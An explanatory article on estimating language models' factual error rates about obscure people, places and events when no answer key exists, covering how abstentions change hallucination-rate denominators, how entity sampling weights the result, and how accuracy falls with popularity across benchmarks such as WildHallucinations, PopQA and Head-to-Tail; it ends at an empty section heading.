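# Measuring factual accuracy about rare people, places and events when the auditor has no answer key

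## What is being measured, and why is there no answer key?

Factual accuracy is the share of a language model's statements that are true. Evaluators usually measure it by asking the model questions and counting how many of its responses match an answer key, a list of answers they already have. A key is easy to assemble for famous subjects. There is often no key for a village, a minor official or a strike that one local newspaper covered in 1974, so an evaluator who wants an error rate has to estimate it some other way. Several families of methods do this, and each depends on an assumption that may not hold for rare subjects. In most of the research behind these methods, the models answer from memory, without web search.

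Suppose an auditor asks a model for a short biography of the deputy mayor of a small town. The answer contains ten statements, including a year of birth, a former job and the date of a first election. The town's website and an old list of election results confirm four of them. The auditor finds nothing that confirms or contradicts the other six, so the model may have made anywhere from zero to six mistakes. Such requests are ordinary. CP24's *Why some Ontario voters are turning to AI chatbots for 2026 municipal elections* (2026) describes people asking chatbots about local races, where few candidates are widely known.

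The deputy mayor is an *entity*, meaning a particular person, place, organisation, work or event. Each of the ten statements is a *claim*, meaning a single checkable statement from the model's answer. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a project that has models write encyclopedia articles from memory and then checks them, requires each claim to name its subject, assert one thing and contain no opinion or hedging. This rule splits "a popular surveyor, born in 1961" into two claims, one about occupation and one about birth year, and drops "popular" as opinion.

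*Ground truth* is the correct answer, which the auditor must know independently of the model. Some questions have no such answer even in principle. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what databases of facts leave out, contrasts a person's place of birth with a person's hobbies. Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether his walks or his liking for chocolate belong on a list of his hobbies. An audit works best on relations like place of birth, where the correct answer is well defined.

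The *long tail* consists of the many entities that are each mentioned rarely, as opposed to the *head*, the few that are mentioned often. The boundary between them is a convention. *TailNLG* (2026) counts the statements about each entity in a category in Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia. The head is the top 20% of entities, which account for 80% of the statements, and the rest are the tail. London falls in the head and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel in the tail. The deputy mayor may have no Wikidata entry, so the choice of list affects which rare entities an error rate describes.

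An auditor can judge a claim *supported* if the evidence confirms it, *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it, or *unverifiable* if the evidence does neither. Failing to find evidence for a claim is rarely enough to refute it. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a database that lists 500 songs by Bob Dylan. If the database has no entry on who wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, the right answer to whether Dylan wrote it is "maybe". The answer becomes "no" once the database names another composer. A missing entry does count against a claim when a list is complete by design, such as a company's payroll or a full official register of councillors, but most sources on obscure people are not complete.

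An *abstention* is a response in which the model declines to answer or states that it does not know. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that draws its questions from a database of facts, also counts responses that deflect the question as abstentions.

*HalluLens* (2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that departs from the model's input or training data, and uses "factuality" for correctness against an established source. Many benchmarks use "hallucination" for both. Under the *HalluLens* definitions, a model that repeats a misprint from its training data gets the fact wrong without hallucinating. Outside auditors can seldom inspect the training data, so factuality is what they can hope to measure.

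### One test, three error rates

An *error rate* is the share of claims that are false, so interpreting it requires knowing which claims are in the denominator. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, divides the wrong answers by all 100 questions, which gives 20%. Robertson and colleagues exclude abstentions and divide by the 70 questions the model attempted, which gives 29%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide by the 50 questions the model got wrong or abstained on, which gives 40%. All of them call the result a hallucination rate. The benchmark's current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps the 2025 definition.

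The formulas measure different things, so none of them is a mistake. Dividing by all questions gives the chance that someone who asks will get a false answer. Dividing by attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model has already given. The remaining formula measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than saying it doesn't know, when it doesn't give the right one.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Take a more cautious model that gets 10 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 70.

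| Wrong answers as a share of | 50 right, 20 wrong, 30 abstentions | 10 right, 20 wrong, 70 abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20% | 20% |
| attempted questions | 29% | 67% |
| questions not answered correctly | 40% | 22% |

The two models tie on the top row. On the bottom row the cautious model looks almost twice as good, although two thirds of the answers it gives are false. This matters most for rare entities, because a model that recognises few of the names may abstain often.

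Partly correct answers complicate scoring further. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "25" when the question asks for a figure to one decimal place and the key has 24.8. They include such answers in the error rate's denominator but don't count them as errors, so a model can lower its rate by answering less precisely.

A reader can convert between the rates if the evaluator publishes enough counts. The share of all questions answered wrongly equals the share attempted times the share of attempts that are wrong; in the example, 0.70 × 0.286 = 0.20. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports accuracy over all questions, accuracy over attempts and the rate of non-attempts. If accuracy over all questions is 50% and the non-attempt rate is 30%, the other 20% must be wrong, apart from any answers the grader could not classify.

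These calculations assume that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. For the deputy mayor, nobody can do that for six out of ten claims, so the error rate is anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how the auditor treats those claims.

### Why the truth is missing

Some claims can't be checked by searching further, because nobody recorded the facts. UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still 'invisible'* (2024) reports that 150 million children under five have no registered birth, and for some of them no document will ever establish a date of birth. Public events can go unrecorded too. According to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), 238 counties in the United States have no locally based source of news, and a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois has essentially no local journalism. A council there may keep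 minutes of its votes, but there may be no record of what an official promised at a public meeting.

In other cases the record exists but is hard for the auditor to reach. Razniewski and colleagues mention printed documents that nobody has digitised and web pages to which no other page links. A telephone call to the town clerk or a day in the county archive may then settle all six of the open claims about the deputy mayor. From a desk, however, the auditor cannot tell this case from the previous one, because the search comes back empty in both. *Evidence coverage*, the share of entities for which the auditor finds any usable source, therefore depends on how hard the auditor looked as well as on which sources exist.

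An auditor can also confuse people who share a name. ChatGPT makes this kind of mistake too. In October 2026 a candidate for the provincial legislature in West Vancouver-Capilano found that it had confused her with other women several times (Jäger, 2026, *Candidate warns voters not to rely on AI for election info*). If the deputy mayor shares a name with a surveyor two counties away, the surveyor's records may seem to confirm a false claim or contradict a true one, and the auditor will not notice that records about the deputy mayor are missing. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) warns that a database that identifies entities only by the text of their names merges those that share a name. Robertson and colleagues guard against this by adding a detail to the question, such as "Robin Williams (1951–2014)". That works when the auditor has a distinguishing detail to add, but for an obscure person the birth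 year may itself be in doubt.

Sources also disagree. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, found Dakar's elevation given as 22 metres in a Wikipedia table and 10 metres in Wikidata, perhaps because the figures refer to different spots in the city. They separate contradictions from differences that only look like contradictions. For example, one source may give the year of a film's release and another the exact day. Two dates for the last episode of a television series may both have been right when entered, if the broadcaster renewed the series in between.

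Where a real conflict between sources remains, the verdict on a claim can depend on which page the auditor happens to open. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) documents this problem within Wikipedia. Some fact-checking schemes, including one in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), add a fourth label for conflicting evidence. An auditor with only three verdicts would do better to mark such claims unverifiable than to side with whichever source came up first. The problem can go unnoticed for rare entities, because many of them have only one source. With nothing to compare it against, the auditor will mistake an error in that source for ground truth.

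### Finding one false claim and estimating a rate

An auditor who wants to know how reliable a model is on local officials needs only the share of its claims that are false, and can estimate that while staying unsure about most of the individual claims. A journalist who wants to print the deputy mayor's year of birth, by contrast, needs to know whether that one claim is true. The auditor's task is like polling, where a random sample of voters gives a rough estimate of how a country will vote without showing how any particular person outside the sample will vote.

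Machine-learning researchers call the second task quantification, or prevalence estimation. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition for such methods, gives the example of opinions on Twitter, where analysts usually care about the proportion of positive posts rather than whether a given post is positive. The distinction matters because a tool can be poor at one task and good at the other.

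Suppose a *judge*, a language model that decides whether another model's claims are correct, examines 1,000 true claims and 500 false ones. It wrongly rejects 170 of the true claims and wrongly accepts 170 of the false ones. More than a fifth of its verdicts are wrong, too many to rely on any single verdict. Yet it rejects exactly 500 claims, which matches the number of false claims because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The numbers come from a toy example in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020), adapted here to claims.

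The errors cancel only by luck. Suppose the same judge grades another 1,500 claims, of which 500 are true and 1,000 are false. If it still rejects 17% of the true claims and accepts 34% of the false ones, it will reject 745 in total. The auditor would then report an error rate of 50% when the real rate is 67%. So a judge whose totals are accurate for famous entities may produce very inaccurate totals for rare ones, where the share of false claims is probably different.

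The remedy also doesn't require a perfect judge. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) describes an epidemic in which laboratories can test only some virus samples for resistance to a treatment but can sequence many more. A classifier predicts resistance from the sequences. Researchers compare its predictions with the laboratory results where they have both, and use the errors to adjust the total. For an auditor of rare claims, spending a day in the county archive to check a claim serves the same purpose as the laboratory test.

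Methods for estimating an error rate differ in what they use in place of the missing key. Accuracy curves track how accuracy falls as entities with known answers become more obscure, then extend the trend to entities without a key. Training-data statistics are used to predict how often a model will get a fact or an entity wrong from the number of times it appears in the text the model learned from. Tests with invented entities use plausible names that refer to nothing real, so the auditor needs no key because any confident biography is false. Consistency checks put the same question to one model many times, since conflicting replies cannot all be right if the question has a single answer. Agreement checks compare several models and try to infer each one's error rate from the pattern of their disagreements. Scoring against retrieved sources means splitting an answer into claims, searching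 for evidence on each and having a judge give the verdict. For correction from a small sample, people establish the truth of a few hundred claims in depth, and the auditor uses the judge's mistakes on those to adjust the judge's count for the rest.

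## Which rare entities does an error rate describe?

An estimated error rate describes the entities on the evaluator's list. Two equally careful evaluators can report very different rates for the same model because one took names from chat logs and the other took rivers from a database.

A formula makes this explicit. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the share of false claims in the model's answers about each entity, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weight that each entity carries. The overall rate is

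R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The error rates (r) depend on the model. The evaluator sets the weights (w), often without meaning to, by deciding where to look for names and which names to discard. An entity that could never enter the sample, such as a deputy mayor without a Wikipedia page in a test built from Wikipedia, has a weight of zero.

Evaluators mostly find entities in one of five ways. They collect names that users mention, let the model supply names, sample at random from a database, sample by level of popularity, or write many questions and keep the ones that models get wrong.

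### Names that users mention

*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took names from one million conversations between people and chatbots. One language model picked out the proper nouns in users' English messages, and a stronger one checked them and removed ambiguous names. The researchers then searched the web for each name, saved up to ten pages as evidence, and dropped every entity left without a usable page. This left 7,919 entities, including Nigeria, a driving school and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. About half had no Wikipedia page.

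Fifteen models each wrote a paragraph on every entity, producing 118,785 responses, and a judge compared the claims with the saved pages. Four of the models could search the web and the rest answered from memory. On a strict score, which gives credit only if the pages support every claim in a response, all eight models in the comparison did worse on entities without a Wikipedia page, including two that could search the web. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most.

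Some of that gap may come from the evidence available to the judge rather than from the answers. The researchers reviewed claims that the judge had marked unsupported and found that 19% to 27% of them, depending on the model, were not mistakes. If this happened more often when the judge had no Wikipedia page to consult, the gap overstates how much worse the answers were.

When a model declines to answer about an entity, that entity drops out of the model's average, so two models' averages can cover different sets of entities. Claude 3 Haiku had 93.4% of its claims supported, against 92.3% for GPT-4o, but it answered for only 73% of the entities, while GPT-4o answered for 95%. On the 5,891 entities that five leading models all answered for, GPT-4o had the higher share of supported claims, at 95.1% against 93.7% for Claude 3 Haiku.

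These models are long out of date, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method of finding names is still useful because it reaches entities that no encyclopedia covers, but it misses others. It would include the deputy mayor only if one of these users had typed the name, no other well-known person shared it, and the search found a readable page.

### Names that the model supplies

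Evaluators who write their own questions can only measure what they thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this availability bias, and built a database named GPTKB to get around it. They started from a single entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompted GPT-4o-mini to list everything it could about him as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". The model then identified which objects were named entities, and each of these became the subject of a new prompt. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing is two and Kyoto is three.

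The researchers stopped the crawl at a depth of ten. By then they had asked the model about 5.8 million names, and it had returned facts on 2.9 million. The API calls cost about $3,500.

A crawl like this reaches entities that other lists miss, but it also collects things that do not exist. GPT-4o-mini made up fictional characters by counting upwards, producing an "Agent 71" and an "Agent 72". A judge that read search results could confirm the existence of 74% of sampled entities, found another 9% plausible and could not verify the remaining 17%, some of which may be real but obscure.

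The same research group has since crawled two newer models. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined the GPT-4.1 results in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) crawled GPT-5.1 with a method that distinguishes entities that share a name, such as Munich the city and *Munich* the film.

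| Model | Entities in the crawl | Not in Wikidata | Claims judged true | Claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 63% | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 57% | 75% | about 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 37% | 94.5% | 2% |

The percentages come from samples and suggest progress, but they don't measure it cleanly. The shares of true and false claims both more than doubled from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1. Both could rise because the judge had called 61% of GPT-4o-mini's claims "plausible", and far fewer of GPT-4.1's. People, not a model, checked the GPT-5.1 claims in the table. Each row also covers a different population because each model supplied its own entities. GPT-5.1's figure also differed in a pilot sample, where the checked statements came without a description of their subject and 83.5% were true.

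These crawls also provide some of the best later evidence on the gap that Zhao and colleagues found. As the GPT-4.1 crawl moved further from its starting point, fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata, yet the share of true claims held roughly steady. But a sample of 100 claims at each depth could easily miss a change of several percentage points. For GPT-5.1, Hu and colleagues (2026) could verify the existence of 96% of entities overall and 90.5% of those absent from Wikidata. Some gap therefore remains in whether the entities are real, though the GPT-4.1 results show no clear gap in the accuracy of the claims.

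That is less reassuring than it looks, because the model chose the facts as well as the entities. Both here and when writing an article for LLMpedia, it can list the few things it has often seen about an obscure person and leave out the rest. It can't choose the fact when someone asks for the deputy mayor's year of birth. An auditor with a narrower interest can at least direct the crawl. *GPTKB Studio* describes a web tool that lets users choose the topic and starting entity, so a crawl could begin from a single county.

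### Random draws from a database

Evaluators can avoid relying on users or the model by drawing entities at random from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. They usually use Wikidata, which had about 118 million entities in August 2025. If every entity is equally likely to be drawn, the error rate describes the average entity in the graph. But evaluators discard many of the entities they draw because the graph lacks the facts needed to check answers about them.

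Robertson and colleagues draw a random batch of Wikidata entities for each question in KGHaluBench. They keep only certain types, such as people, businesses and paintings, and choose the less common types first so that people don't dominate the sample. They skip any entity that has fewer than three usable facts or is missing popularity statistics, which include page views and page length. The second rule probably excludes entities without a Wikipedia article. The model then has to write about 200 words on the entity and include three specified facts, for example Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children.

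Their main score is even further from a population rate. A correct fact earns one point out of three, and so does abstaining from the whole question. The researchers then multiply the result by the estimated difficulty of the questions, relative to the average, so that drawing harder questions doesn't lower a model's score. GPT-5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 65.6%, but that isn't the share of its claims that were true. Two other figures are closer to an error rate. About 8% of GPT-5's attempted responses failed to match the entity's description, and in the others it got wrong or left out 24% of the requested facts.

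In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) randomly sampled Wikipedia titles until they had 10,000 suitable entities, then prompted models to give all the information they could about each. A suitable entity had an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata. The researchers also had a language model rate how informative and unambiguous each entity was, and dropped those with low ratings. These requirements are sensible for a benchmark that needs reference material, but they exclude entities such as a councillor with a three-line article, even though the draw is random.

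### Draws controlled for popularity

A purely random draw contains very few famous entities, which makes it hard to compare famous and obscure ones. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) solve this in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* by sorting entities into popularity levels and sampling from each. Their data cover 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models.

The researchers excluded most rivers before sampling. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, of which 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page. Removing stubs, the articles that Wikipedia's editors mark as too short, leaves 17,783, or about 4% of the original list. The researchers acknowledge that this tilts the sample towards popular entities, and explain that they had nothing to check the others against. The "tail" in their results therefore consists of the less popular rivers among those with a reasonably full English article.

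Each class has three tiers, each of which received a third of the class's Wikipedia page views in 2024. The top tier for rivers contains just 81, including the Rio Grande and the Yangtze. GPT-5 and two small open models wrote about every entity, and a judge checked each claim against the entity's Wikipedia page.

For all three models and all three classes, the share of claims that the page supported was highest in the top tier and lowest in the bottom one. GPT-5's figures were 74%, 63% and 50% for rivers and 88%, 85% and 63% for disasters. Some of the remaining claims may be true but missing from the page, especially where the article is short.

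### One model, two error rates

Results by tier let a reader see how much the weights matter. Suppose a county has 1,000 officials, 100 of them well known, and 80% of users' questions are about those 100. A model makes false claims about the well-known officials 10% of the time and about the others 50% of the time.

| | Well known | Obscure | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 10% | 50% | |
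| Weight if every official counts equally | 10% | 90% | 46% |
| Weight if every question counts equally | 80% | 20% | 18% |

The two bottom rows describe the same model. A typical user gets a false claim 18% of the time, while 46% of the model's claims about a typical official are false. Someone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot for everyday questions needs the first number, and an official who wants to know how accurate the model is about people in local government needs the second.

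The difference is large in real data too. In the three tiers, 12%, 15% and 37% of GPT-5's claims about disasters were unsupported. Each tier has a third of the page views, so weighting by views gives the plain average, 21%. Weighting every disaster equally gives about 36%, because nearly all of the 3,706 disasters with an English page are in the bottom tier. Braslavski and colleagues report an overall figure equivalent to 34%, because their sample has 20, 92 and 888 disasters in the three tiers.

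Page views only approximate what people ask chatbots, and they differ between groups of readers. The correlation between views of English and Chinese pages was 0.62 for rivers but 0.16 for disasters, so weighting by Chinese readers' interests could give a different error rate. Companies that run chatbots have better data in their own logs on what people ask. An outside auditor who lacks such data can publish the error rate for each stratum, so that readers can apply their own weights.

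### Questions kept because models fail them

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, instead selects questions by how hard they are for models. In the original version, Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write questions from authoritative publications in fields such as law, health and engineering. They tested the drafts on models from many laboratories and used the results to ensure the final 6,000 were difficult. The answer to one question is the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. Many of the questions are therefore about specialist facts rather than rare entities, and every answer appears in a published source.

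Models answer without web search and are told to respond only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100 and an abstention counts as zero. In November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. Artificial Analysis now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Scores rose even though version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy.

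The benchmark's "hallucination rate", which leaves correct answers out of the denominator, can look alarming beside more familiar rates. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly. Its score of 46 means that it answered 22% wrongly, which leaves 10% for abstentions and partly correct answers. The same results give three rates:

- Over all questions, its error rate is 22%.
- Over attempted questions, it is between 22% and 24%, depending on how many of the remaining 10% were abstentions.
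- By the benchmark's definition, it is 22 out of 32, or 69%.

The same arithmetic works for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose hallucination rate is 11%. It must have answered about 59% of questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly. It gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but made far fewer mistakes.

An auditor can't use any of these rates to estimate how often a model is wrong about specialist facts in general, because the evaluators chose questions partly by whether models failed them. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 draft questions wrong, its error rate is 5%. If an evaluator then discards 800 questions that every tested model answered correctly, all 50 mistakes are among the remaining 200, and the error rate rises to 25%. Discarding another 100 such questions would raise it to 50%. To work back to the original 5%, a reader would need to know how many questions the evaluator discarded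 and how the model did on them.

Filtering the questions this way distorts a ranking of models less than it distorts an error rate, since every model faces the same questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, so the order hardly depends on which part of the set an evaluator uses. But both parts went through the same kind of selection, and the order could change on easier questions or on questions about local officials. Jackson and colleagues caution against assuming that their groupings of models by reliability carry over to question sets of different difficulty. The filter can also be unfair to the models used to build it, because it keeps questions they got wrong. A newer model may have different weaknesses, which the filter was not built to select for.

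## How does accuracy change as an entity becomes rarer?

An auditor who has no answers for obscure entities can test a model on better-known ones and measure how fast its accuracy falls as they become less famous. For example, to estimate how often a model gives the wrong birth year for local politicians, the auditor collects politicians whose birth years are on record and gives each a popularity score, such as last month's views of their Wikipedia page. The scores range from a handful to millions, so the auditor groups them by powers of ten (10 to 100 views, 100 to 1,000 and so on). The auditor then asks the model for each politician's birth year and plots the share of correct answers in each group. If accuracy falls steadily from one group to the next, the auditor can extend the curve to estimate accuracy for politicians too obscure to be in the test.

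Extending the curve below the least popular group tested is a forecast, unlike the ordinary benchmarking that precedes it. The forecast works only if the score reflects how much the model could have learned about a person, the curve keeps its shape below that group, and the obscure people in the test resemble those missing from it.

### Scoring popularity

Ideally, an auditor would score rarity by counting how often each fact appeared in the model's training text. Outside auditors seldom have that text, so most use a substitute.

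Page views are free and easy to look up, but they measure readers' interest rather than the amount of text about someone. A councillor who resigned in a scandal last week may have thousands of views and still be almost absent from a model's training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by ignoring views after December 2024, when the studied model's training data ends. Page-view statistics begin only in July 2015, so people whose fame peaked earlier can still score too low.

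Even so, page views correlate fairly well with models' familiarity with names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models. A model that assigns a high probability to a person's name may still get their birth year wrong.

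Other auditors count an entity's links or statements in a knowledge graph. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) puts entities with 15 to 100 links in a "coarse" tail and those with fewer than three in a "fine" tail. These counts depend on what volunteers and automated imports have added, so a village can look prominent because somebody uploaded a census. Robertson and colleagues combine several statistics, including page views, links, page length and the number of outside databases that list the entity. This reduces the effect of distortions in any one statistic, but a person without a Wikipedia page will still score low on several of them.

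The choice of popularity score matters because different scores often rank entities differently. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares links in a knowledge graph, mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and page views. The rank correlations between them were only 0.24 to 0.35, so an entity that one auditor counts as rare could easily be in the middle of another's list.

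Counting the documents in the training data that mention an entity comes closest to the ideal, but names make this difficult. A page about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". A search for the full name misses these mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" also returns pages about the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to identify the entity behind each mention in Wikipedia, then trained small models on the labelled text. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity using these labels mentioned it, compared with as low as 27% when they searched for text strings.

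An entity can also be common under one name and rare under another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts mentions of the entity separately from mentions of the exact name in the question. For example, if every newspaper calls a politician by a nickname, a model may be much worse at identifying the politician by the name on the ballot.

### The first accuracy curves

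Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that name both Dante and Florence. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of text for about three weeks to identify the entities in each document. They then compared the counts with models' answers to two existing sets of trivia and search questions.

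Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), answered 25% of the trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts were rough, since in a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something related to it.

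Counting only the documents that mention the subject gave a similar trend overall, but this count no longer correlated with accuracy among questions with fewer than five relevant documents. Page views also describe only the subject of a question, so they may separate famous people from obscure ones but fail to show which obscure people a model will get right.

The evidence is against the idea that questions about rare entities are simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the background text for one of the question sets were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) held difficulty fixed by asking the same multiple-choice question about a common entity and a rare one, and GPT-4o scored 93.9% on the common entities but 85.8% on the rare ones.

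To test whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each frequency group and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first version had already done badly on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents matter for well-covered facts, but it could not have detected much of an effect for rare ones.

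*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a test that does not require access to training data. It has 14,000 questions, generated from Wikidata, on 16 kinds of fact, such as occupation and place of birth. Each subject's popularity is measured by its monthly page views. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and a version of the far larger GPT-3 got 19%.

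How accuracy changed with rarity depended on the kind of fact. Models named a film's director more accurately when the film was more popular, but their accuracy on which country a place is in was high and showed no trend with popularity. Models can often guess a country from the sound of a name, and they can get some colour questions right by always answering "red". An auditor who mixes guessable facts with birth years will get a curve that fits neither, so each kind of fact needs a separate curve.

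These curves apply to models answering from memory. When Mallen and colleagues added a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to the question, accuracy improved most for unpopular subjects. But GPT-3 answered 10% of the questions correctly without the paragraph and wrongly with it. A chatbot that searches the web therefore needs a separate curve.

### When accuracy and error rate fall together

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, let models answer "unsure", which shows why an auditor needs to plot abstentions as well as accuracy. They wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academics and general subjects. They sorted entities by popularity and divided them into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity, as Braslavski and colleagues later did. They measured popularity by traffic, such as votes on a film, where they could, and otherwise mostly by the number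 of recorded facts.

The table gives their results for two models. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the abstentions.

| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16% | 30% | 54% | 65% |
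| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13% | 33% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6% | 39% | 55% | 86% |

Both models gave fewer correct answers in the tail. Llama 2 abstained about equally often in every group, and its wrong answers rose as a share of all questions. GPT-4 abstained much more often when the entity was obscure, so its share fell from 23% to 16%, even though the answers it did give were more often false. An auditor who plotted only this share might mistakenly conclude that GPT-4 was more reliable on rare entities.

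The prompt also affected accuracy. When Sun and colleagues replaced the sample question in ChatGPT's prompt with one of the same type as the question it was about to answer, ChatGPT attempted more questions. In the tail, its share of correct answers rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 10.5% to 20.2%. Accuracy still declined from head to tail. An auditor who wants to predict errors in everyday use should therefore test the model with the same instructions it has there.

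The tail group is also very broad. By vote count, it includes 99.94% of the film and television titles in the study. Its average therefore gives little information about how accuracy changes between a film with a small following and one that almost nobody has seen, which is the part of the curve an auditor would need to extend.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

The founding studies tested models that are now years out of date, and they usually explained errors on rare facts by saying the models had not learned them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on their benchmark, WikiProfile, which has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They found that the strongest models had stored most of these facts but could not always produce them.

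One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has *encoded* a fact, meaning stored it in some form, the researchers show it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it, and it passes if most of its gradable responses to either task are correct. To count as *knowing* the fact, the model must answer four questions without the article, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk, and get each one right most of the time.

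The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without "thinking", the step-by-step text that some models produce before an answer. With thinking, recall failures fell to 11% or 12%.

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro:

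| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Multiplying the rows gives the share of facts that the model had encoded and could recall. Without thinking, that share is 84% for popular pages and 60% for rare ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. With thinking, it is 95% and 79%, and the gap shrinks to 17 points. The same model's accuracy can thus fall with rarity at different rates depending on whether it uses thinking, so an estimate from one setting doesn't carry over to the other.

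The findings of Calderon and colleagues do not establish that frontier models have stored nearly everything about rare entities. Wikipedia is a prominent source that developers are likely to include in training, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold for other sources. The encoding test might also overstate what models have stored, because an article's opening paragraphs can help a model infer the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

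Models are less accurate about less prominent subjects. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and scored 201 models on the 1,311 that remained after filters for shared names and ambiguous labels. Some questions asked for a computer scientist's specialism and one piece of evidence, such as a real paper title or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer these reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Popularity scores were an imperfect guide here too, as two researchers with similar citation counts could get entirely different responses. Models seemed to recognise people whose work had broad influence more reliably than people with many minor papers.

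A model can also recall only some of the accounts that sources give of a fact, which a single-answer key does not detect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on obscure facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest models almost always recalled at least one account, but recalling all of them was much harder. The best open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52% of the facts. If the key lists only the account that a model leaves out, the auditor will count a documented answer as an error.

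### Ambiguous names

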